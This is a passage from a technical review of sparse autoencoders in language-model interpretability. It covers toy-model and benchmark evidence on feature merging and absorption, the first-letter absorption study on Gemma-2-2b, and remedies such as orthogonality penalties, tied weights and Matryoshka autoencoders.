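| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 (6) |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0 | 115 (4) |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34 | 120 (6) |

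Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every combination, but the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. Doubling the number of latents helped much more than changing the nesting fraction, but even then only 3.6% of features had their own latent at a cosine of 0.95.

More training did not change the outcome. Plascencia doubled the number of training steps for the most successful combination with 256 latents, and the median cosine rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary training on small random batches reached almost the same result about 64 times faster. This made it affordable to run all 165 combinations, for another 3,300 runs, and again there were no recoveries and no merges. (A third of these runs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered 256 features.)

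### Why the absence of merges is weak evidence

None of the 3,500 runs produced a merge, but this is not strong evidence against Till's argument and Levine's prediction, because recovery failed just as completely when no features were nested. In the small-batch runs, the best share of features with their own latent was 4.6% without nesting and 4.5% with every pair nested. To learn what nesting does, we need an autoencoder that finds the features when they are not nested. These runs lacked that baseline, which the four-feature experiment had.

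The definition of a merge is also much stricter than that of recovery. A latent counts as matching a feature if it is within about 18° of the feature's direction, but it counts as a merge only if it is within about 3° of the plane containing the two features. Few latents met even the looser standard, so the test had little chance of finding a merge.

The nesting in this experiment also does little to favor merging. The following estimate is not in the paper and assumes the features are perpendicular. Feature strengths vary between 1 and 2, so the parent can be as little as half as strong as the child, and absorption should be partial. The best tilt for the child's latent is about 28° to 32°, depending on λ. If every pair were nested and every child's latent tilted this far, the total L1 penalty would be only about 1.3% lower than with clean latents, because each nested child is so rare.

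Plascencia calls this rarity a flaw in the design. Raising the nesting fraction makes the children dependent on their parents but also 32 times rarer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A nested child appears in only about 256 of the 262,144 training samples. Their rarity alone could explain why the median cosine fell slightly when most pairs were nested. The experiment also used only one random set of feature directions and plain L1 autoencoders.

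### What the dense codes show about the encoder

Plascencia leaves open why the trained autoencoders differ from Levine's optimum. The cause could be the encoder, the larger number of features, the limited data or the path training took. The number of active latents is a clue to the cause.

In 64 dimensions, an exact L1 code never needs more than 64 active latents, whatever the dictionary. The average number of active latents was between 75 and 123 in all ten combinations, so the encoders were not producing the best codes even for the dictionaries they had learned. Some of the extra activations may be negligible, since the count includes any activation above 10⁻⁸.

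A dense code can also reconstruct every input perfectly without representing any true feature. For example, 128 latents can form 64 opposite pairs along perpendicular axes, with one latent active in each pair. This code needs a total activation of about 27 on an average input without nesting, compared with 12 for the true features, so the L1 penalty favours the true features if the encoder can detect them.

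Detecting the active features is difficult when so many features share the space. Suppose the encoder measures each feature by projecting the input onto that feature's direction. With eight active features, the projection for an inactive feature varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.54. A threshold at strength 1 would then give about eight false alarms among the 248 inactive features, as many as there are active features. Even the best encoder directions would only roughly halve the false alarms.

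O'Neill and colleagues proved this kind of limit for one-layer encoders. It explains why a standard autoencoder can't reproduce the exact codes that Levine's result assumes. But it doesn't fully explain why the decoder directions were wrong, because the directions learned in another experiment were good even though the space was even more crowded.

### Failure without nesting, correlation or an L1 penalty

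In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with an average of 20 active per input. The autoencoders used no L1 penalty. Each had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so it had enough latents for all the features and could activate enough of them for an average input.

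Even in the simplest version, where every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs, three of the four architectures recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did similarly badly. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the input alone. All three architectures explained about 67% of the variance in the data, which could pass for reasonably good reconstruction.

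The exception was TopK, which recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its stricter rule of exactly 20 active latents on every input, which leaves training fewer alternative solutions. TopK's encoder also has a single layer, so a crowded space doesn't by itself prevent such an autoencoder from learning the right directions.

Merging probably doesn't explain the other failures. Any two features fired together on only about 1 input in 25,600, and they fired independently of each other. Without a spare latent or a shortage of active ones, none of the pressures discussed so far would favour a latent that combines such a pair. Wrong directions can therefore result from a failure of training, even when the true dictionary fits all the limits.

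The second version varied the features' firing rates from about 1 input in 300,000 to 1 in 16. TopK now recovered 43% of the features, and the other three each recovered between 7% and 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The recovered features were almost all common ones, so the autoencoders missed a smaller share of feature activity than these percentages suggest. An autoencoder that recovered exactly the most common 8% of features would cover about 55% of all feature firings, and one that recovered exactly the most common 43% would cover about 99%.

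Till had also predicted that rare features would lose their latents, and that those latents would represent composites of common features instead. Korznikov and colleagues did not test what the unmatched latents represented, so their result supports the first half of his prediction but does not show that merging is the reason.

One possible explanation is that reconstruction improves long before the decoder directions stop changing. Korznikov and colleagues observed this in a JumpReLU autoencoder trained on language-model activations. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, close to its final 86%, but most decoder columns were still near their random starting directions. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared TopK autoencoders trained from different random starts on a small network for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch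 20, but the decoder directions kept becoming more alike across runs for over 1,000 epochs.

Longer training may therefore help in some cases, but doubling it did not in Plascencia's experiment. The loss barely changes in either situation, so it is hard to tell from the loss alone whether longer training would help.

### A benchmark with nesting and correlation

*SynthSAEBench* is the only one of the three toy models with both nesting and correlation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of its 16,384 features into 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root feature, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. No two children of the same parent fire together, and children fire more strongly when their parents do.

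The generator draws a hidden number for each feature, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. Shared random factors make some of these numbers rise and fall together, so their features tend to fire together. Some features fire far more often than others, and about 34 features are active on an average input.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each. None came close to identifying the true features perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed below them at similar levels. Matryoshka's maximum F1 between the latents' firing and that of their matched features was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

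Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on this benchmark but got a different ranking. To score recovery, they take each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and average these values over all features.

| Architecture | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 100 | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 90% | 95% |
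| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 84% | 89% |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 80% | 89% |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 77% | 84% |

Matryoshka autoencoders came last here, although they did best in the original study. The two groups used different training settings and scores, and the original comparison did not include TopK. The disagreement suggests that training details matter a lot, even on the same data.

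Every architecture recovered features better with an L0 of 100 than with 20. The true average L0 is 34, so this agrees with the earlier finding that setting L0 too low does more lasting damage than setting it too high.

Crowding differs widely among the large toy models. A rough measure of it is the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions. This gives the typical size of the false signal in an inactive feature's direction, relative to the signal from an active feature.

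| Toy model | Features | Dimensions | Active features | False signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, Braun and Millidge | 512 | 256 | 5 | 0.14 | L1 autoencoders came close to the true directions |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 0.21 | partial recovery |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | 0.25 to 0.35 | L1 autoencoders recovered at most 5% |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal firing rates | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK recovered nearly all, three others almost none |

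The L1 results are consistent with crowding being a main obstacle, since recovery was good in the least crowded model and almost absent in Plascencia's. But TopK succeeded in the most crowded model, so the training method matters too.

### Tests that vary one property at a time

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the strength of the correlations while keeping everything else the same. As correlations grew stronger, most autoencoders explained more of the variance, but their F1 scores fell slightly. The average cosine between latents and features showed no clear trend. They consider these results consistent with autoencoders mixing correlated features to improve reconstruction, and suspect that nesting and crowding mask most of the effect.

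The correlations in this test were weak, which may also explain the small effect. According to the recipe in the paper's appendix, a typical pair of hidden numbers has a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative, at the standard setting. The researchers raised the setting to 2.5 times its standard value, but the generator scales the correlations down when they are too large to be valid. Calculated from the recipe, the typical correlation should level off at about 0.08. Two features that each fire on 5% of inputs would then co-occur only about 38% more often than by chance, whereas a nested child whose parent fires on 5% of inputs co-occurs with it 20 times as often as by chance.

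In another test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied how much each feature's strength fluctuates. Larger fluctuations improved the match between latents and feature directions for every architecture, and L1 autoencoders had the best match when fluctuations were largest. The researchers do not know why L1 did so well. The result agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which varying strengths increase the loss from using a composite latent. But they suggest a simpler reason for the general improvement, that strong firings make a feature's direction stand out.

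The benchmark also tested Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, so they can find better codes than a one-layer encoder. They had the best reconstruction on the benchmark but poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions to increase crowding, these autoencoders explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Bringing an encoder closer to exact coding therefore doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder finds the true features. The scores don't show whether the wrong latents combined co-occurring features or were arbitrary directions that happened to fit the data.

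None of these results isolates the effect of sparsity on nested features, partly because the autoencoders have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that the autoencoders learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. That would cover all the features in the top three levels of the trees but leave 6,784 of the 8,192 features in the lowest level without a latent. The parents' latents could then mix in parts of the missing children through feature hedging, even without a sparsity penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this mixing as part of the problem a good autoencoder should solve, because autoencoders for language models probably have too few latents as well.

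Their only test of nesting used deeper trees, with two children per parent and six levels below the root. The ranking of the architectures stayed broadly the same. But this change also put nearly all 16,384 features into trees, and they ran no comparison without nesting. The generator can raise the children's firing probabilities to make up for the times when their parents are inactive. Researchers could therefore switch nesting on and off while keeping firing rates roughly constant, which Plascencia's design did not allow.

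## How often do features co-occur in real text, and do language-model autoencoders merge them?

Which features occur together in real text depends on the language and subject matter, and some pairs are far easier to merge than others. Most of the evidence from language models is about the autoencoders' latents, because the features are unknown. The best-documented merger involves a feature that researchers could label themselves, the first letter of a word.

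### Nesting, topics and free combination

Features co-occur naturally in at least three ways. Some are nested, so one always comes with the other, as a dog is always an animal and "short" always starts with S. Others belong to the same topic, like "topology" and "proof", which often appear together although either can appear alone. Others, like colours and shapes, combine freely, so knowing one gives no information about the other.

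| Kind | Toy models that imitate it | Merging it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting | the four-feature model with a parent and child; the trees in *SynthSAEBench* | absorption, without any reconstruction error |
| Shared topic | the five-feature model in *Sparse but Wrong*; the shared random factors in *SynthSAEBench* | composite latents, and mixing when latents or activations are too few |
| Free combination | the compass experiment with colours and shapes | composite latents, if a latent is spare or serves a rare feature |

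The third kind is enough for Till's argument, because merging two features reduces the sparsity penalty by the same amount each time they occur together, whether or not by chance. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, but must then activate two for a blue square. With nine latents, it can use one for each combination and activate only one.

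In a December 2024 post, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom follow Chris Olah in calling the first scheme a compositional code and the second a local code. They suggest that a language model may benefit from the compositional code because it is more flexible, while the sparsity penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the local one. If so, the autoencoder's latents would misrepresent how the model stores the information.

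When features combine freely, the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a model has features for 50 topics and 1,000 common words. A compositional code needs 1,050 latents, one per feature, while a local code needs 50,000, one per topic-word pair. Even the local code would fit in the widest autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues trained. Topic and word features also co-occur often, because a topic feature presumably stays active for whole paragraphs, including every common word in them. The first composites worth having would pair a topic with one of the most frequent words, such as "the".

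### Features that never come apart

If two features with directions t and m always fire together in the same proportion, every activation contains some multiple of t + m. A single feature in that direction would produce the same data, and so would any other two directions with the same sum. No autoencoder, with or without a sparsity penalty, could therefore recover t and m from these activations.

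Adding t alone and watching the model's output might not settle the matter either, because the model has never encountered t alone and was not trained to respond sensibly to it. Till's definition requires a true feature to have an understandable causal role, and by that definition it is doubtful that there are two features here.

Merging two features is an error only if they sometimes occur separately. For an autoencoder short of latents, the break-even ratio given earlier was about eight joint appearances to one solo appearance at λ = 0.1. When the ratio is higher than that but the features are not always together, they can be told apart in the data, but merging them still gives a lower loss.

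Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a formal test for whether a feature with several dimensions is really a sum of simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. To apply this to real activations, they search for the rotation that minimizes the information one axis gives about the other. For the circle of weekdays in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the minimum was 0.95 bits, so they treat the circle as one feature.

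In the compass experiment, this definition supports the objection to the equal-strength data, where the two diagonals never co-occur. It does not support the objection to the independent-strength data, where colour and shape are the independent parts.

### How often latents fire together

Clarke and colleagues measured co-occurrence between latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. For each pair, they compared how often both latents fired on the same token with how often they would if they fired independently. For GPT-2, they used seven autoencoders with between 768 and 49,152 latents, and ignored activations below 1.5 to reduce noise.

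The observed co-occurrence rates varied more widely than expected by chance. Many pairs of latents fired together much less often than they would if they were independent, while some fired together more often. Pairs that fired together more often than expected became less common as the autoencoders got wider.

The average rate of co-occurrence also fell with width, mostly because wider autoencoders have more latents. The widest had 64 times as many as the narrowest, so if the same number had been active per token in both, an average pair would have co-occurred about 4,100 times less often in the widest, whatever the latents represented. Only the comparison with chance shows anything about how latents are related.

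Clarke and colleagues conclude that most latents are independent and a small fraction form clusters, but the size of that fraction depends on their method. They linked latents by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. They then removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 latents, so a latent outside every cluster may still be correlated with many others.

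Jaccard similarity also gives nested pairs a low score. If "starts with S" fires on 5% of tokens and "short" on 0.01%, their similarity is only 0.002, even though "short" never fires without "starts with S". This was partly deliberate, because Clarke and colleagues wanted to discount pairs in which one latent covers all the tokens of the other. But their clusters therefore contain little information about nested features, which are the easiest to merge.

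A larger problem is that merged features do not show up as co-occurring latents. Suppose an autoencoder has latents for "red", "circle" and "red circle", and the first two do not fire on red circles. The "red" and "circle" latents then never fire together, even though the features occur together. Some of the pairs that co-occurred less often than chance may be mergers of this sort, while others may belong to topics that rarely appear together. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small autoencoder might have separate latents for "red" and "circle" where a larger one has "red circle". The decline in co-occurrence with width could therefore mean that latents become cleaner, or that more of them become composites.

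### Combinations that stayed separate

In some of the clusters, the autoencoder kept features separate. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found seven latents for the days of the week and an eighth that fired on weekdays without a space before them. The Friday latent and the eighth were about equally active on "Friday" without a space. A composite for that combination would have reduced the L1 penalty by 29%, but the autoencoder did not use one.

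Competition for latents may explain this. One latent for the missing space serves all seven days, while composites would require seven. The seven day latents may still include the space as a default that the eighth latent corrects, since they fire alone on weekdays that do have a space. Someone who looked only at the eighth latent's strongest examples would probably mistake it for another Tuesday latent.

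Two latents can also fire together without two features being present. In Gemma-2-2b, a latent for "some of" and one for "all of" were both active on phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of", and the balance shifted towards "all of" as the quantity increased. These phrases don't contain both meanings, so the two latents seem to mark positions on a single scale. In other clusters, several latents for different uses of "how" fired together when the grammar was ambiguous, perhaps because the model had not resolved which use was meant.

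The quantity cluster came from an autoencoder with an average L0 of about 80. In another autoencoder for the same layer, with an L0 of 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster in which the categories were much more distinct. This is weak evidence that tighter sparsity favours one latent per case, because it is a single example that they picked out by eye.

### "The" in mathematical prose

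Till's evidence from language models was feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' narrowest autoencoder, with 512 latents, had one latent that fired on "the" in mathematical prose. Their autoencoder with 16,384 latents had two, one that fired on "the" in mathematics, especially complex analysis, and another that fired on "the" in topology and abstract algebra.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the true features are very specific. If so, the narrow autoencoder's latent summarises several of them. This is plausible because different nouns follow "the" in topology than in complex analysis, and a model that predicts the next word could benefit from the distinction.

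In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till argues that the model probably has separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for each branch of mathematics. In his account, a narrow autoencoder combines "the" with mathematics, the most common pairing, and a wider one adds "topology" or "abstract algebra". If combined latents cover every context in which "the" appears, the autoencoder no longer needs a general latent for "the". He attributes the clusters of similar latents to topics in the training text, which make certain features appear together.

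Till's reading has consequences for the angles between latents, which we can calculate by assuming that the features are perpendicular and contribute equally:

| Pair of latents | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| "the" in mathematics, "the" in physics | 0.50 |
| "the" in mathematics, "the" in topology | 0.82 |
| "the" in topology, "the" in abstract algebra | 0.67 |

The topology and algebra latents are closer to each other than the mathematics and physics latents are, because they share two features out of three instead of one out of two. Clusters should therefore become tighter as an autoencoder gets wider and its latents more specific. Bricken and colleagues did find denser clusters in wider autoencoders. A commenter on Till's post found that latents in another autoencoder, trained on GPT-2 Small, were also much closer to their neighbours than random directions would be, even to the hundredth-nearest.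 But specific features with related meanings could also have related directions, so neither observation favours Till's reading over the other.

A stricter test would compare differences between latents. If the latents are sums, subtracting the latent for "the" in physics from the latent for "the" in mathematics should give the same direction as the same subtraction for "of", because the word cancels out. Till proposes a similar test. He would look for separate latents for "the" and for mathematical prose in an autoencoder trained to keep its directions apart, then check whether they add up to the combined latent. If this worked for many groups of features, he would conclude that splitting is an artefact of the autoencoder. However, a model with a specific feature for each kind of "the" might arrange them in the same pattern, so success would be less conclusive than he suggests.

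On a third reading, the many latents for "the" might be samples from a continuous range of contexts, and so neither sums of separate features nor features in their own right. Engels and colleagues describe a similar effect for features with two dimensions. Reconstructing such a feature from just two latents usually requires both to be active, which a sparsity penalty discourages. A large autoencoder should instead learn many latents that point in slightly different directions within the plane, and use whichever is closest. Engels and colleagues relied on this to find the weekday circle, by grouping latents with similar decoder directions.

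### A silent latent for words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by studying the first letters of words. Each word's first letter is known, and they could check whether the language model used it. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2b and Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on that model.

They gave the model a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to name. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. The weights of the probe for S, for example, estimate the direction that represents "starts with S". For each probe, they looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

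No autoencoder's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. Low-L0 autoencoders tended to have latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At a high L0, the latents missed fewer words but had more false alarms.

In layer 3, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

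Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6 points, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. They then removed the part of latent 1085 that pointed in the probe's direction and found that setting the rest to zero had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the latent's S component, not from the rest of what it represents about "short".

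Even at a cosine of 0.12, merging can avoid most of the L1 penalty for representing the parent feature. Suppose the component of latent 1085 along the probe is the parent and the rest is the child, at right angles to it. The parent is then only about an eighth as strong as the child, and absorbing it would avoid about 94% of the penalty for representing it, compared with 59% when both features are equally strong. The latent would also be hard to recognise as a composite, because its cosine with the child alone would be 0.99.

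Gemma Scope's autoencoders are JumpReLU models, whose training penalises the number of active latents rather than using an L1 penalty, so absorption reduces that number by one. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in the L1 autoencoders they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in the TopK autoencoders they trained on the Llama model.

The missing latent also affects attempts to change the model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. In the best cases, this substantially changed the letter the model named. But the edit completely changed the model's answer for some words and had no effect on others, as we would expect if other latents carry the letter for some words. The edits worked better in autoencoders with about 16,000 latents than in those with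 65,000.

### Measuring absorption across autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues estimated how common absorption is. To allow for ordinary splitting, they counted two latents as representing a letter if adding the second to a classifier improved its F1 by more than 0.03. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's latents. A word counted as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's cosine similarity with the probe was above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

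The rate rose with width and sparsity, although it varied widely between letters. The increase with width fits Till's argument but not feature hedging, because extra latents should reduce hedging.

The measure probably misses many cases. It requires the letter's own latents to be completely inactive, so it excludes partial absorption, and it also excludes cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, because by then the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect whether or not absorption has occurred.

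Chanin and colleagues consider their rate an underestimate for these reasons, but it could also include false positives. The cosine threshold of 0.025 is very low, since Gemma-2-2b's activations have 2,304 dimensions and about one random direction in nine would exceed it. The test therefore depends mainly on the effect of removing the latent. Removing a latent for the word "short" could have a large effect simply because later layers work out the spelling from the identity of the word. The researchers ruled this out for latent 1085 by removing the probe's direction separately, but the general measure does not include that step.

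The trend has since appeared in other autoencoders. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applied a version of the first-letter test to ReLU and TopK autoencoders of three widths. Averaged over the 26 letters, absorption increased with width and sparsity. However, some autoencoders showed no real absorption, so the problem seems to depend on the settings and is not an unavoidable result of training an autoencoder on a language model.

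### Taking "Einstein" apart

First letters are nested features, but Till's argument also covers features that can each appear alone. Most of the evidence for those comes from comparing autoencoders of different widths. Leask and colleagues, working mainly with GPT-2 Small, moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, they took the latent to contain information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If reconstruction got worse, the latent duplicated something already there, and they replaced the smaller autoencoder's corresponding latents with it.

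These swaps lowered the number of active latents on average while improving reconstruction. Composites would explain the drop because one latent represents two features, whereas ordinary splitting replaces one active latent with a more specific one and leaves the number unchanged. Absorption would also lower the number, as would fewer mistaken activations, so the result supports merging but does not show which features merged.

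Some latents in the larger autoencoders resembled several latents in the smaller one, which Leask and colleagues interpret as a sign of composition. In GPT-2, they counted two latents as similar if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it barely qualifies. For an equal mixture of three, the figure is 0.58, so the method would miss this composite and classify it as new. A latent that matches two others either is an almost perfectly equal mixture of them or lies between two latents that were already similar, so some of the composites the method finds may be simple interpolations.

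Leask and colleagues also trained "meta-autoencoders", sparse autoencoders whose inputs are the decoder directions of another autoencoder. A meta-autoencoder represents each of the other autoencoder's latents as a sum of a small number of more general directions. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of the general directions resembled latents from smaller autoencoders.

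This shows that the Einstein latent shares directions with more general concepts, which could happen for several reasons. The latent might just be the sum of those concepts. The model might have a separate Einstein feature, to which the autoencoder added the "scientist" direction through absorption, because text about Einstein is nearly always about a scientist. Or the model might place its Einstein feature close to "scientist" because the two have similar effects on its predictions, in which case the autoencoder would have merged nothing. A meta-autoencoder could return the same list of concepts in all three cases, and its own sparsity penalty may influence how it divides the directions.

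Researchers could adapt the first-letter study's method to distinguish these cases. They could train a probe for "scientist" on other people's names and check whether the general scientist latent fires on "Einstein". If it fires at full strength, the overlap saves no activation and is unlikely to result from the sparsity penalty. If it doesn't fire, they could remove the probe's direction from the Einstein latent and see whether the model still treats Einstein as a scientist. To identify a pure composite, they would also need to check whether anything specific to Einstein remains after subtracting all the general directions.

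## Can the training be changed so that features stay separate, and what does that show about the cause?

If autoencoders merge features because this uses fewer latents or less activation, keeping the features separate should make reconstruction worse at the same L0. If merging is only an accident of training, a remedy could separate the features without making reconstruction worse. Nearly all the proposed remedies keep the sparsity pressure and add something that opposes merging, so a drop in merging doesn't by itself identify the cause.

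### A penalty on similar directions

A composite latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the clean latent for each of the two features it combines. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till therefore proposed penalising the sum of the absolute cosines between all pairs of decoder columns. He also proposed using this penalty to test the assumption that true features are nearly perpendicular. If they are, the penalty should barely harm reconstruction, and the autoencoder should find features that a standard one misses. Much worse reconstruction would count against the assumption.

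This could work because the new penalty doesn't depend on how often the features occur, whereas a composite latent reduces activation only when they occur together. In Till's three-feature example, the absolute cosines add up to 0 for the clean latents and 1.41 for the merged ones. At λ = 0.1, if the pair occurs together on 1% of tokens, merging lowers the sparsity penalty by less than 0.0006 per token on average, so a coefficient of about 0.0004 on the new penalty is enough to cancel that reduction.

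For nested features, as the child's latent begins to tilt towards the parent, the L1 saving grows in proportion to the tilt. A penalty on the absolute cosine also grows in proportion, so it prevents any tilt if its coefficient is larger than λ times the share of inputs with both features. A penalty on the squared cosine is almost flat near zero, so it can shrink the tilt but never remove it.

A commenter on Till's post soon tried the idea on a one-layer language model, with 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. The reconstruction score fell slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, and L0 rose slightly, from about 17 to about 18. The commenter did not test whether fewer latents were composites. Many cosine similarities clustered around 0.05, which the commenter suspected was the lowest value possible for so many latents. A standard bound puts that limit at about 0.04, so the penalty rather than the data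 may have determined many of these angles.

The penalty did not help in the toy model with two colours and two shapes. Anders and colleagues tried one version with signed cosines and one with absolute cosines. Both depend only on the angles between latents, and the four composites have the same angles between them as the four true features. The penalty is therefore the same for both sets and does not turn the latents from the composites toward the true features.

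The version with absolute cosines also left some latents stuck as duplicates. Suppose two latents point east, one north and one south, so one of the east latents should turn to point west. Its absolute cosines with the other three add up to 1 at the start but 2.12 when it has turned 45 degrees, so the penalty keeps it from turning. Pointing west would not lower the penalty either, because opposite latents have an absolute cosine of 1, just as identical ones do. Anders and colleagues did not rule out that the penalty could work in larger models.

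### Orthogonality in language models

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty to BatchTopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents. It penalises the square of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent. Comparing all pairs would be slow, so at each step it divides the latents at random into eight groups and compares only within groups. A version that computed the penalty only every fifth step took 11% longer to train than BatchTopK. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalises the squared dot products of all pairs, in a TopK autoencoder.

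Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption than with plain BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b at an L0 of 70. The table gives their results at the same L0 for layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B.

| Autoencoder | Absorption rate, Gemma | Absorption rate, Llama | Variance explained, Gemma | Variance explained, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.371 | 0.490 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.148 | 84.3% | 76.9% |
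| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.070 | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.022 | 81.1% | 72.2% |

The orthogonality penalty lowered absorption by more than half in both models and reduced explained variance by less than one percentage point. Some absorption remained, as we would expect from a squared penalty.

The evidence on composites is weaker. Korznikov and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder, like the one that broke down the "Einstein" latent, on the decoder columns. It explained 34% of the variance in OrtSAE's columns on Gemma's layer 20, compared with 49% for BatchTopK. But the penalty directly pushes columns apart, and columns pointing in unrelated directions are hard to rebuild from shared parts whether or not they match true features, so random directions would also do well on this test.

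9% of OrtSAE's latents had no close counterpart in the BatchTopK autoencoder, while only 1.5% of the BatchTopK autoencoder's latents had none in OrtSAE. Till had predicted that a penalty like OrtSAE's would uncover missing features. However, a latent could also lack a counterpart because the penalty had merely pushed it into an unused direction.

The examples from Korznikov and colleagues come closer to the arithmetic test Till had in mind. A BatchTopK latent that fired on "Queen" was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles. Another, for "jaw", was close to a sum of latents for that word, for mouths and for the letters "aw". They selected latents whose cosine similarity to such a sum was above 0.95, so the examples don't show how common these composites are.

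An orthogonality penalty has no obvious effect on feature hedging, because when a latent mixes in a feature that has no latent of its own, there is no second column for the penalty to compare it with.

### Changing the encoder

Under absorption, the parent's latent stays inactive when the child is present because its encoder has a negative weight on the child's direction. If the encoder and decoder must share weights, the decoder has that negative weight too, so the parent's latent subtracts some of the child's direction from the reconstruction even when the parent occurs alone.

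This explains why tying the weights removed absorption in the toy experiments of October 2024, even with the L1 penalty in place. But with ten features in nine dimensions, the reconstruction was no longer perfect, probably because a tied encoder can't tilt away from neighbouring features without distorting its decoder. The researchers had not tied the weights on a language model, and warned that tying them might not prevent composites of features that can each occur alone.

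Tied weights would prevent the arrangement in Till's example, because the latents for the single features could not switch off when the composite fired. Tied weights still permit some merging, though. Suppose two perpendicular latents, one for the parent and one for the child, rotate together until one points along the sum of the two features and the other along their difference. They still reconstruct every input perfectly. The total activation falls from 2 to 1.41 when both features are present and rises from 1 to 1.41 when the parent is alone.

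By this calculation, which is not in the original post, the rotated latents have a lower L1 penalty if the child is present more than 41% of the time that the parent is. In the toy experiment it was present 20% of the time, so the clean solution had the lower loss. The clean solution is also stable against small rotations, so training might keep it even above 41%. The colours and shapes are a harder case, because a tied encoder can produce either the clean latents or the composites.

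*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the Matching Pursuit encoder described earlier, which chooses latents one at a time, so that each new latent explains something the previous one did not. This could help with hierarchies, but it does not remove the reward for merging. If a composite latent is available, it matches an input with both features better than either clean latent does, and leaves nothing for a second latent to explain. The parent's latent then stays inactive without needing a negative weight.

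### Matryoshka autoencoders

A Matryoshka autoencoder groups its latents into nested dictionaries of increasing size, the largest of which contains every latent. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) add up the reconstruction errors of all the dictionaries in the training loss, so each dictionary has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents.

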